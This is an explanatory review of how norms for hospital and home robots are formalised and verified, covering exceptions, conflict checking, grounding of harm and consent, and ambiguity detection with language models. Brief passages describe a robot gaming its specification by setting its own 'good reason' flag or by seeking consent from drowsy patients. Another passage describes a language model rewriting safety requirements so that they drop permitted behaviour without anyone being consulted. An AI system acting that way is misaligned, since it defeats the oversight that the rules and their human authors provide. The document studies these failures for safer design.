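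One example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. Respect for the user's autonomy suggests that the robot should open the curtains when she tells it to. If she is undressed, however, it should keep them closed to protect her privacy and explain why. If she is undressed and highly distressed, it should open them after all. Always ranking privacy above her instructions, or always below them, gives the wrong answer in one of the two undressed cases, but a rule with an exception to its exception gives the right answer in both.

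Some of the same researchers, working with others, turned this form into a language that software can check. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give this rule for a robot that assists people in their homes:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | when HumanOnFloor |
| Duty | then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |
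| Exception | unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) |
| Duty under the exception | then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute |

Names that start with a capital letter stand for events, and the others stand for conditions the robot can check. The robot must call for help within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person is responsive but does not agree to the call, the robot must hold off for one minute.

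The word "unless" can be misread. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, follow the philosopher W. V. Quine in treating "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not rule out her joining remotely from Rome. "Never touch a patient unless there's a fire" allows the robot to pull a patient out of a fire but doesn't require it to. The words "in which case" add a duty, so the engineer has to ask the nurse whether the robot *may* touch a patient in a fire or *must*.

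A chain of exceptions can also be ambiguous. Suppose the robot must come when a nurse calls, unless a patient is asleep nearby, in which case it waits, unless the fire alarm is sounding, in which case it leaves the ward. It is unclear what the robot should do if a nurse calls while the alarm is sounding and nobody is asleep. Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it, so the alarm matters only if somebody is asleep, and the robot comes to the nurse. They mention the other grouping as an alternative. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the last clause priority over the others, so the robot would leave. The curtain rule gives the same result under both readings, so the difference is easy to miss.

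Troquard and colleagues also translate the curtain rule into ordinary logic, with a separate line for each combination of conditions. A program can redo this translation whenever someone adds an exception, so the engineer doesn't have to rewrite the formula by hand. Their versions for logic programming treat as false anything the program cannot prove. If the camera fails and the program has no record that the user is dressed, it treats her as undressed and keeps the curtains closed, unless it can prove that she is highly distressed.

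The language uses the word "otherwise" to introduce a duty that follows a breach. An engineer could write "when ExitBlocked then ClearExit within 1 minute otherwise SoundHorn within 1 minute". If the exit is still blocked after a minute, the robot has another minute to sound its horn, and it complies with the rule if it does. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives a grammar in which "otherwise" can follow only a duty to do something, not a ban. The rule therefore cannot begin with "don't block the exit", so the blocked exit counts as a circumstance to deal with rather than as a breach.

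### Checking the rules against one another

The first version of the rule about people on the floor banned the emergency call for four minutes whenever the person did not agree to it. This had two faults. First, it could conflict with the home robot's rule to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounded one minute after somebody had fallen and refused help, the robot had to call by minute three but was not allowed to call until after minute four. Shortening the ban to one minute fixed this, because a one-minute ban cannot cover the whole of a two-minute window. Second, an unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the rule forbade the call when it was most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues added the condition that the person must be responsive, so the robot needed a way to check this, such as asking "Are you okay?".

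Feng and colleagues built a tool that looks for such faults automatically. It translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be satisfied at once. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems and reviewed them by hand. The tool then found the following faults, not counting six warnings that the rule-writers judged to be false alarms.

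| Fault | What it means | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every case | Whenever this rule comes into play, no robot can obey all the rules | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | The same, but only in particular circumstances | 20 |
| Redundancy | The other rules already imply this one | 8 |
| Too strict | The rules prevent the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Too lax | The rules allow something that the rule-writers wanted to prevent | 38 |

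The manual review had missed the 20 conflicts, probably because each arose only in narrow circumstances. The tool took less than a minute per system, but it does not search for every kind of conflict, so finding none does not prove that none remain. The number of exceptions varied widely between systems. The 31 rules for the dressing robot had 39 exceptions, while the 28 rules for a system that monitors drivers' attention had three.

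### A closed list or an open clause

Suppose the engineer lists fires and falls as the only exceptions to the ban on touching patients. A verifier can check that rule. But if a pipe bursts and floods the room of a patient who cannot get out of bed, the robot must leave her there, even though the nurse would have allowed an exception for floods as readily as for fires.

The engineer could add "or there is another good reason", but a verifier cannot evaluate "good reason" unless the world model has a variable for it. If the robot's own software sets that variable, the robot can comply by setting it to true every time it touches someone.

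Longer lists of exceptions help, but they will not remove the problem. Townsend and colleagues quote the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could formulate a rule with all its qualifications, let alone learn it or reason with it. Calinescu and colleagues say that determining when a set of exceptions is sufficient is an open problem in the field.

Some compromises leave the verifier something to check. The formula could allow contact in a fire, during a fall, or after a nurse has authorised it by pressing a button, an event that the world model can include. But waiting for a nurse to press a button, like referring unclear cases to the nurse in charge, takes too long if a patient is choking. Alternatively, the engineer could let the robot's software judge what counts as a good reason but impose a limit on force that no reason can override. The verifier could then prove that the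 robot never grips anyone harder than the limit allows, though not that it touches people only when it should.

The harm an overly strict rule does depends on who else can act. On a staffed ward, a porter can fetch the patient from the flooded room, so a short list of exceptions may be enough. A robot alone with somebody at night needs more. But the robot has to recognise correctly when each exception applies. If it is allowed to drag patients out of bed in a fire, a faulty smoke detector could make it do so when there is no fire. An exception may therefore do more harm than good if the robot cannot reliably detect the situation it covers.

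### Asking for exceptions

When an engineer asks a nurse "What are the exceptions to this rule?", the nurse has to recall cases she may have left out because they seemed too obvious to mention. A question about a concrete conflict gives her the case: "A patient has collapsed and isn't answering. Under your rule, the robot may not call for help. Is that what you want?"

Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. After seeing the faults, the people who wrote the rules mostly added a rule (60 per cent of the changes) or refined one (23 per cent). They rarely deleted or merged rules. Feng and colleagues report that the tool led the rule writers to consider missing cases. The examples also started discussions about what the rules were for, such as whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect their health sensors.

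The study did not compare concrete conflicts with a request for a list, so it is not evidence that conflicts work better. The rule-writers were also co-authors of the paper, although different co-authors developed the tool. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a small trial in which a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each used two versions of the tool. It concludes that the newer explanations of conflicts helped them, but both versions showed them faults in existing rules, so this trial does not establish whether conflicts work better than a request for a list either.

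A solver can also find conflicts only among the rules and conditions people have given it. "Never touch a patient" conflicts with nothing on its own, so the solver won't find the burning-room exception unless another rule requires the robot to get people out. Before running the solver, the engineer would do well to collect the ward's other duties, starting with its evacuation plan.

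## Tying "person", "harm" and "consent" to variables in a model

Once the engineer has settled the scope, thresholds and exceptions, she might write the nurses' demand as ∀p G ¬Harm(p), meaning that nobody is ever harmed. A verifier cannot check this formula until somebody defines Harm using variables in the world model, such as positions, speeds and forces. This step is called grounding.

Two people can approve the same formula and mean different things by it. A nurse may take Harm(p) to mean that the robot touches p with any force, while the manufacturer takes it to mean that p needs medical treatment. If the robot grips a patient's arm and leaves a mark that soon fades, it has broken the rule as the nurse understands it, but not as the manufacturer does. Comparing the formulas they approved would not reveal the disagreement, because the formulas are identical.

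The nurse and the manufacturer disagree because they have different labelling functions. A labelling function, usually written L, maps each state of the system to the set of statements that are true in it. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) explains that a run of the system through states x₀, x₁, x₂ becomes the sequence L(x₀), L(x₁), L(x₂), and that the formula applies only to that sequence. The paper counts a translation as correct if exactly the same sequences satisfy both it and the intended formula. The translation here passes that test, although the two people who approved it disagree about the patient's arm.

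### How translation programs choose variables

Many programs that turn English into temporal logic divide the work into lifting, translation and grounding. For "eventually pick up the package from room A", lifting replaces the action with a placeholder, giving "eventually prop1". Translation turns this into F prop1, and grounding replaces the placeholder with a statement about the system, pick_up(package1, roomA). *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives its program a description of what each symbol means, which the program needs to choose between two formulas of the same shape.

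Until recently, researchers mostly measured the first two steps. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), English, Walker and colleagues report that accuracies often exceeded 90 per cent, but typically for formulas that still contained placeholders. They built three small worlds (a warehouse, a set of traffic lights and a search-and-rescue site) where the correct grounding is known. Existing programs lifted and translated reliably but struggled to ground phrases such as "the glass for alcoholic beverage", which should become wine_glass.

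*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a later program that does much better. The program reads a list of everything the system has a symbol for, picks an action or property, and then considers only objects of the matching type. The paper reports a score of 95.5 per cent for logical equivalence with the correct grounded formula, 1.4 times the best earlier result.

That helps with wine glasses, but less with "harm". A generator produced the sentences in the three worlds by starting with symbols and finding words for them, so every phrase had a matching symbol. A hospital's world model probably has no symbol for harm, so the engineer must construct one from quantities with units and thresholds. According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most earlier work on translation did not need to handle such quantities.

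### People, and people the robot has detected

In ∀p G ¬Harm(p), p ranges only over the people in the world model. If the modeller included patients and visitors but forgot staff, the proof doesn't rule out the robot harming a porter. It also doesn't cover a patient behind a closed door unless the model allows her to open it.

People affected later are easy to leave out too. If the robot leaks oil and somebody slips on it twenty minutes after the delivery, a trace that ends with the delivery won't contain the fall. The engineer can extend the trace, or add a variable for oil on the floor and forbid that instead.

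The robot also has to rely on its sensors. A rule that it can follow would be

∀p G ((detected(p) ∧ dist(p) ≤ 1) → speed ≤ 0.3)

where ∧ means "and". A verifier could prove that the robot always obeys this rule, and the proof would not protect anyone the detector misses.

In an invented example, the robot passes 20 people on each delivery, and its detector has a one in 1,000 chance of missing each of them. If the misses are independent, it detects all 20 with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98 per cent. So about one delivery in 50 includes somebody the proof doesn't cover.

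Suppose the verifier has proved that the robot never injures a detected person, and tests suggest that it injures one in 10,000 of the undetected people it passes. The expected number of injuries per delivery is then 20 × 0.001 × 0.0001, or two in a million. That is twice the limit in the probability reading of "don't endanger anyone", despite the proof.

An average miss rate can also hide a much higher risk to some people. If 2 per cent of the people the robot passes are lying on the floor, and the detector misses 5 per cent of them but nobody else, the average miss rate is still one in 1,000, but a patient who has fallen has a one in 20 chance of being missed.

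How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it misses the same people as the first. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². A camera and a laser scanner that each miss one person in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million. But if both miss the same people on the floor, the second sensor adds nothing.

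It is better to keep "person" and "detected person" as separate variables. The specification should be about people, the robot's policy can use only detections, and the world model should connect the two with a measured miss rate, ideally one for each posture and kind of patient. The verifier's bound then includes the people the robot misses. A single trained network should not both steer the robot and define "person" in the specification, because anyone it overlooked would not count as a person in the formula, and running her over would not violate it.

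### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to define harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with more precise ones. An engineer who writes "injury" instead of "harm" in effect follows his advice, but the nurses may also care about pain, fear or a missed dose.

The most widely accepted definition is comparative. It holds that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Let a be the action taken, ā a default action to compare it with, y the outcome that followed, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off an outcome leaves her. In the simplest case, the harm is

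h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* would have followed ā, given that a led to y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

where the sum covers every outcome y\* that the default action could have led to. The max means that only outcomes better than the actual one count towards harm. Worse ones count towards benefit, which has a matching formula.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest through an allergic reaction. They assume that surviving untreated, resisting treatment 1 and being allergic to treatment 2 are independent.

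| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive but would have died untreated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |
| Patients who die but would have survived untreated | 0% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |

If survival has utility 1 and death 0, and the default action is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A rule about harm therefore distinguishes the treatments, which a rule about survival rates cannot do. A hospital might face the same choice between two robots that catch falling patients, if one of them sometimes injures people who would have regained their balance.

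Richens and colleagues also show how a system could weigh harm against benefit by maximising U − λh, where U is the benefit, h is the harm and λ is how averse the system is to doing harm. The two treatments tie when λ = 0, but when λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

However, the harm cannot be calculated from outcome statistics alone. A trial would show that 50 per cent of patients survive without treatment and 80 per cent with either treatment. Those figures are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2 for each treatment, depending on how many of the patients who died after treatment would have survived without it, which nobody can observe. The modeller has to supply a causal model, which describes how each variable depends on the others, and the estimate of harm will be only as accurate as that model.

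No labelling function can detect counterfactual harm from one state, or even from one trace, because detecting it requires comparing that trace with another that never happened. The specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind can include such counterfactual queries. An engineer could therefore write a rule that limits the expected harm per delivery, but not in the temporal logic used so far.

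### Harm as causing someone to end up badly off

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of well-being that the person can expect. In their definition, an event harms her if two conditions hold:

- She ends up below the default: U(o) < d, where o is the actual outcome.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome.

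The second condition relies on a technical definition of causation. To test whether the event was a cause, the modeller changes it to the alternative and may hold some other variables at their actual values. If the outcome then changes, the event was a cause. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, changing the event to the alternative with no variables held fixed would not have left her worse off.

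Their example of a self-driving car shows why they distinguish harm from strict harm. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its passenger, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. His utility is 0.5 after hitting the fence, 0 after hitting the vehicle and 1 if he is unhurt. If we hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence, so the car harmed him. But in reality, doing nothing would have led to the worse crash, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

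Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and he is right that he would have swerved to safety, the harm becomes strict. The verdict therefore depends on which actions the modeller lists. The same complaint would apply to a hospital robot whose model contains only "brake" and "carry on".

### Pre-emption, failure to benefit and the choice of baseline

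The table applies both definitions to hospital versions of cases from this dispute. The last two cases are based on objections that Richens and colleagues raise against the other definition.

| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knocks a man over a second before a runaway trolley would have | Harm, if the modeller asks about the robot's direct effect | Harm |
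| The robot carries water past a thirsty patient who was not due any | No harm | No harm |
| The robot takes its usual corridor, and a thief robs a visitor in another one, where its camera would have deterred him | No harm | Harm |
| The robot breaks a patient's glasses, and a visitor gives her an identical pair | Harm, if the modeller asks about the robot's direct effect | No harm |

The first case is one of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another can. A plain comparison shows no harm, since the man would have fallen anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed that the trolley did not hit him, so he stays on his feet if the robot leaves him alone. Richens and colleagues also find harm, by ignoring the robot's effect on the trolley, but the modeller has to decide to ignore it. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the result she wants.

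Richens and colleagues answer that the freedom is necessary, and give two stories with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals one dollar from a man before a better thief can steal two. In the other, a sniper gives a captive a quick death before his captor can torture him to death. Most people would say that the thief harmed his victim, but many would not say that the sniper harmed the captive. A formula that uses only the causal structure and the utilities has to treat the two cases alike. The definition of Beckers and colleagues could treat them differently, because it lets the default utility vary with the context.

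The case of the thirsty patient tests whether a definition counts a failure to benefit as harm. With a suitable default, neither definition does. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to carry on with the round, which is what the robot did. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is that of a patient without the extra water. If the robot brought her water every afternoon but skipped her today, both defaults would change, and skipping her would count as harm under both definitions.

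The theft is a harder case for Beckers and colleagues. To count it as harm, they must set the default higher than the utility of a visitor without her purse. But the robot's choice of corridor was also a cause of her loss, so by the same default the robot harmed her too. In the case of the broken glasses, their first condition fails because the patient ends up no worse off than she expected. Yet many people would say that the robot harmed her and the visitor made up for it.

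Choosing a default action is also difficult. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches it, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the right action. They would compare the drug with no drug to determine whether it hurt the patient, and would use the guidelines as the default when judging whether a doctor who withheld it was negligent.

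The engineer faces the same choice whenever the robot is late. If it brings a painkiller at 10.20, and a porter would have brought it at 10.10, it has done good compared with no delivery, but harm compared with the porter, because the patient waited ten minutes longer. Neither definition specifies which comparison to use, but to apply either one she must write down her choice, and the nurses can then object to it.

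For a verifier, the comparative definition is probably more practical. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general under their definition, though they expect real models to be small enough to check exhaustively. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even a simple model of drug doses has continuous variables. A model of a busy corridor would have many continuous variables.

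### Consent as a state machine

A robot that lifts patients out of bed needs a rule such as "never lift anyone without their consent". Valid consent generally requires that the patient knows what she is agreeing to, can understand it and decide, agrees to something specific, and can change her mind.

A snapshot of the ward cannot show whether these conditions hold. When the robot's arms are under Mrs Osei at 10.05, every position and force could be the same whether she agreed at 10.00 or refused. The world model therefore needs a variable that records what happened earlier. A state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them when certain events occur, can do this. The following one tracks Mrs Osei's consent to being lifted.

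| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | A nurse explains the lift to her | Informed |
| Informed | She agrees, and the nurse judges her able to decide | Given |
| Informed | She says no | Refused |
| Given | She says stop | Withdrawn |
| Given | The lift ends, or the plan for it changes | Not asked |
| Refused or Withdrawn | She asks to discuss it again, and a nurse explains the lift | Informed |

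Any other event leaves the state unchanged. The engineer can now write

G (start_lift(Osei) → consent(Osei, lift) = Given)

The formula requires consent only when the robot starts a lift. If it required consent throughout, the robot would violate it as soon as a patient said "stop" in mid-air, whatever the robot did next. A second rule should cover withdrawn consent, for example by requiring the robot to set the patient down gently within ten seconds of her withdrawing it.

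Each patient needs a separate machine for each kind of act, so that agreeing to a lift doesn't count as agreeing to a wash. With 30 patients and four kinds of act, that makes 120 machines, though they can all share one design.

The table also keeps Mrs Osei's consent in force if she agrees and then receives a sedative, a decision that is easy to overlook. This is normal for surgery, where patients agree before the anaesthetic, but a ward might want consent to lapse if she becomes confused. The hospital has to choose, and the modeller then adds a row.

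Some of the events are hard to detect. A robot can record that it played an explanation but not that the patient understood it. If the engineer counts playing the explanation as informing the patient and a nod as agreement, a robot that learns to complete as many lifts as possible may start asking patients when they are too drowsy to refuse. Having a nurse confirm that the patient understood and agreed is slower but harder to exploit.

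### When no variable fits

"Don't frighten the patients" is a reasonable demand, but an engineer can't express it in a world model that contains only positions, speeds and contact.

She can add a variable for fear. She would then need a way to measure fear, such as a button for patients to press, and a model of how the robot's behaviour affects fear. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model must be detailed enough to express the specification, but that a more abstract model can make verification easier. An extra variable may therefore make the proof slower or infeasible.

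She can use a stand-in, such as a rule that the robot never approaches a bed faster than 0.5 metres per second. Since a good planner will exploit any gap between the stand-in and what it stands for, it helps to choose one that is too strict rather than too loose. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety without being necessary. If the robot stayed five metres from every patient, it would probably frighten very few of them, but it could not deliver anything to a bedside.

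Or she can report that the model cannot express the demand. Translation programs may not have this option. *GinSign*, for example, defines grounding as a function that assigns some symbol to every placeholder, with no option for "none of these". Given "frighten" and a list of only contact, speed and position, it would have to choose one of the three, and the resulting formula would look as sound as a correct one.

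In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) filter requirements before translating them. They wrote 71 requirements for three systems, including a coffee-delivery robot, and judged that 19 could not be verified in their kind of model. They then described the model's limits to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and asked it to sort the requirements. It correctly rejected 14 of the 19 and wrongly rejected three of the other 52.

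The modelled system has no memory and cannot detect physical damage, so as it stands it could not represent a patient's earlier consent or an injury. Tagliaferro and colleagues expect later checks to catch requirements missed earlier. A syntax check will catch a formula that mentions a variable the model lacks. But if the translator has substituted a variable that does exist, the formula is grammatical, and only the second check, in which another language model compares meanings, could catch the error.

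Their program discards whatever it rejects, which saves computing time. When the rejected item is a safety demand, the engineer should instead tell the nurses that the proof doesn't cover it, so they can deal with frightened patients in some other way, such as having a staff member walk beside the robot for the first week.

### Which choices a lay person can settle

Many of these choices need no technical knowledge. A nurse can say whether staff count as people to protect, whether a mark that fades by lunchtime is harm, and whether a patient who agreed to be lifted yesterday has to agree again today. She can also choose the baseline for harm, if the engineer asks whether it counts as harm when a painkiller arrives ten minutes later than a porter would have brought it.

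Some choices that look technical can also be presented as cases to the person making the demand, without any mention of holding variables fixed. If she says that the robot harmed the man whom the trolley would have hit anyway, the modeller knows to look at the robot's direct effect.

Other questions are factual, such as how often the detector misses someone on the floor, whether the camera and the scanner fail together, and whether the patients a robot injures would have been fine without it. The nurses cannot answer these, so a modeller has to take measurements or state assumptions.

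Deciding whether to accept a stand-in takes both the modeller's knowledge of what a better variable would require and the nurse's knowledge of what she meant. The nurse can judge whether the stand-in is close enough only if the modeller shows her cases where it differs from what she meant, such as a robot that keeps to the speed limit but terrifies a patient by approaching the bed slowly and silently in the dark.

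## How language models detect rival readings

A nurse can choose between two readings of her demand only if somebody has noticed both. People often overlook the second, so Davis proposed giving a requirement to ten readers and comparing their interpretations. A language model can stand in for those readers. Its output is partly random, so if an engineer asks it to translate the same sentence into logic several times, the formulas may differ in meaning. Several tools treat such differences as a sign that the sentence is ambiguous.

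### Comparing formulas with a solver

Formulas that look different can still mean the same thing, so a tool can't simply compare them as text. The usual method has four steps:

1. The engineer or the model lists the variables that every formula must use, and some background facts, such as that distances are never negative.
2. The model translates the demand several times, starting afresh each time.
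3. An SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic, compares the formulas two at a time and gives an example of any difference.
4. The tool groups formulas that always give the same verdict, and flags the demand if there is more than one group.

Take "slow down for visitors and patients in wheelchairs". Let v mean that the person ahead is a visitor, p that she is a patient, w that she is in a wheelchair, and s that the robot is going slowly. Three translations might be:

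- A: (v ∨ (p ∧ w)) → s
- B: ((v ∨ p) ∧ w) → s
- C: ¬s → (¬v ∧ ¬(p ∧ w))

For each pair, the solver looks for a situation that the first formula allows and the second forbids, and then for one the other way round. It finds neither for A and C, which are the same rule written differently, so they go into one group. For A and B, the first search finds nothing, because A is the stronger rule. The second finds a robot passing a visitor on foot at full speed, which B allows and A forbids. A tool that searched in only one direction could have missed the difference. (*ClarifySTL*, a tool from 2026, uses no solver for this step: *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes translating the candidate formulas back into English and having a language model compare them.)

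Whether the tool detects an ambiguity depends on the background facts. In the water-tank requirement, the four readings of "the water level" differ only when there are waves. If the background facts include a constant water level, the solver will put all four readings in one group and the tool will report no ambiguity.

### VERIMED's test on a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, applied this method to 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Their tool, VERIMED, counts two formulas ρ₁ and ρ₂ as equivalent if the solver can satisfy neither of these, where C stands for the background facts:

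C ∧ ρ₁ ∧ ¬ρ₂

C ∧ ρ₂ ∧ ¬ρ₁

Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times, using a fixed list of 85 variables. VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, or 19 per cent. Some of the differences between translations were about boundary values. One requirement set a limit on air in the blood line for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set a different limit for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

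VERIMED then showed the model the situations where its formulas gave different results and told it to rewrite the requirement. It repeated this until all five translations of the new text were equivalent. After the rewriting, it flagged none of the 64. The table shows the effects of some of the changes.

| Subject | Original | Rewritten | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air in the blood line | Both ranges include a flow of 200 | Only the lower range includes it | The stricter limit applies at 200 |
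| Drug against clotting | The pump doses at "the set rate or set volume" | It doses at "exactly the set rate" | Dosing by volume is no longer an option |
| Blood pump, once staff confirm that the filter is empty | It "cannot be started" | It cannot be "started or kept running" | A pump that is already running must stop |

The first change may be harmless, but the other two alter what the machine may do. A dialysis nurse might approve of both, but nobody consulted one. The five translations now agree because the model wrote a sentence that it translates consistently, and they could also have agreed if it had chosen the wrong reading. He and colleagues got a similar result when a model rewrote the rule on torture until its judges agreed, and in doing so removed a duty from the rule.

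VERIMED shows the final text to the user, who can edit it. But a user who sees one clear sentence has little reason to suspect that the original had another reading. Showing her the two readings before rewriting the text would be safer.

Hall and Eiers also translated their formulas into English and back into logic, and all 64 kept their meaning. A formula for the wrong reading would pass this test too. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether a formula matches the writer's intent, and they did not compare VERIMED's 12 flags with human readers' judgements.

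Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Five translations can't form more than five groups, but the paper lists 14 groups for the requirement about the drug and six for each of two others. It also reports that 44 per cent of all formula pairs agreed. If 52 of the 64 requirements had five equivalent translations each, at least 81 per cent of the pairs should have agreed. Perhaps the tool took extra samples for some requirements, in which case the 12 flags do not come from five samples alone.

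VERIMED largely cannot detect two kinds of ambiguity. Its formulas describe one moment at a time, so it can only approximate requirements such as that a pump stop and stay stopped. It could not properly compare the three readings of the nurse's stop button, which differ in when the robot must be stationary. It also can't detect a difference that its variables don't express. In another experiment, Hall and Eiers put a fault into each of 64 requirements, and the tool detected 63. It missed the last because the faulty and correct versions came out the same in the available variables. For the same reason, a solver would find no difference between the nurse's and the manufacturer's understanding of ∀p G ¬Harm(p).

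### Kiro's two thresholds

VERIMED flags a requirement if even one formula differs from the rest. Kiro, a commercial programming environment in which AI agents write software from a list of requirements, also takes into account how the formulas divide. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* (2026) describes this optional check, which the tool runs on the list before the agents start writing.

The check measures disagreement by semantic entropy. As *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains, the version that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 groups a model's answers if each implies the other, then calculates the entropy of the groups. Kiro does this with formulas and uses a solver to form the groups. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy in bits is

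H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If ten translations of a demand fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332, or about 1.3 bits.

The next step depends on two configurable thresholds. Below the lower one, Kiro adopts the formula that most samples agree on. Above the higher one, it treats the model as unable to formalize the sentence reliably, discards the translations and requests new wording. Between the two, it asks the user a clarifying question. The table applies these rules to ten samples, with invented thresholds of 0.5 and 1.8 bits.

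| Sizes of the groups | Entropy in bits | What Kiro does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Adopts the formula |
| 9, 1 | 0.47 | Adopts the majority's formula |
| 5, 5 | 1.00 | Asks about the two readings |
| 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 | Asks about the two largest groups |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.97 | Discards all of them |

The last row could be a mistake. "A nurse must always supervise every robot" has four valid readings, and a model that produced them about equally often would be translating well, but with these thresholds Kiro would treat its output as unreliable. Entropy measures how widely the samples are spread, not whether any of them is wrong. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of samples. It is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, for five samples and 3.3 bits for ten, so five samples could never reach a high threshold of 2.5 bits.

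When the entropy is between the thresholds, Kiro computes a "semantic diff" between the two most common readings, which identifies the situations where their verdicts differ and the part of the sentence that causes the difference. A language model turns the result into a question with two options. The maker's example is "remove the record", which could mean deleting the record permanently or hiding it from users but keeping it for audits. Option A always keeps the requirement as it is, and option B changes it in a specified way. In the 6, 3, 1 case, the question leaves out the reading that appeared once.

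The user can also let another language model answer the questions. This is convenient when a requirement has dozens of small ambiguities, but then a model is once again choosing the reading, perhaps without any person having seen the alternatives.

A reading can also disappear before the ambiguity check begins. Kiro first has a model rewrite rough requirements in more detail, because a vague sentence may translate into a single yes-or-no variable, which leaves a solver nothing to analyse. In the example about records, one requirement was to remove the record and another was to keep it for audits. The model resolved the conflict during rewriting by choosing to keep the record. The second requirement makes that a sensible guess, but the person who wrote the first may have had a legal duty to erase the data.

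After the ambiguity check, the solver looks for rules that conflict and for situations that no rule covers. It also generates examples of what the rules allow and forbid. There can be far too many to show, so a language model picks the ones that seem surprising given what the user wants, and the user confirms them or changes the rule.

Only Kiro's maker has reported how well this works, and it gives no figures. It says language models are "quite good" at formalizing individual requirements but need to improve at supplying facts that everyone in a field takes for granted, such as that nobody can cancel an order before placing it. If such a fact is missing, Kiro may report an ambiguity that matters only in impossible situations. For the hospital robot, it might ask about two readings that differ only when the robot is on two floors at once. Kiro prompts the model for background facts several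 times and keeps those that come up often, which removes occasional mistakes but not ones the model often repeats.

### Readings that sampling misses

If a model produces a certain reading with probability p in each sample, and the samples are independent, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a reading with a 10 per cent chance, five samples will all miss it 59 per cent of the time, and twenty samples 12 per cent of the time. An engineer needs 29 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Some of the 52 requirements that VERIMED did not flag may therefore have a less common second reading.

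If p is zero, more samples don't help. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives an example in which a small model wrote three programs with the same misunderstanding, so their semantic entropy was zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives a similar example with five wrong answers and points out that the measure rates such unanimous answers as reliable. The water-tank requirement could easily produce the same result, since a model trained on engineers' texts might use the minimum level every time, as the engineers did.

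A model asked to list the readings may not find them all either. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, gave models ambiguous questions about databases, such as a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. They told the models to consider what the user might mean and to answer each interpretation. The best of the models not trained for this task, with 235 billion parameters, found every reading for only 18.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

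Training helped a great deal. Saparina and Lapata trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and rewarded it for covering all the correct answers to ambiguous questions and for not inventing extra ones for clear questions. It found every reading for 74.1 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and for 49.1 per cent in a collection that it had not trained on. They conclude that taking more samples from a model isn't enough to produce the full variety of readings. Their method needs training questions with several known answers, though, and a hospital is unlikely to have many safety demands whose readings somebody has already worked out.

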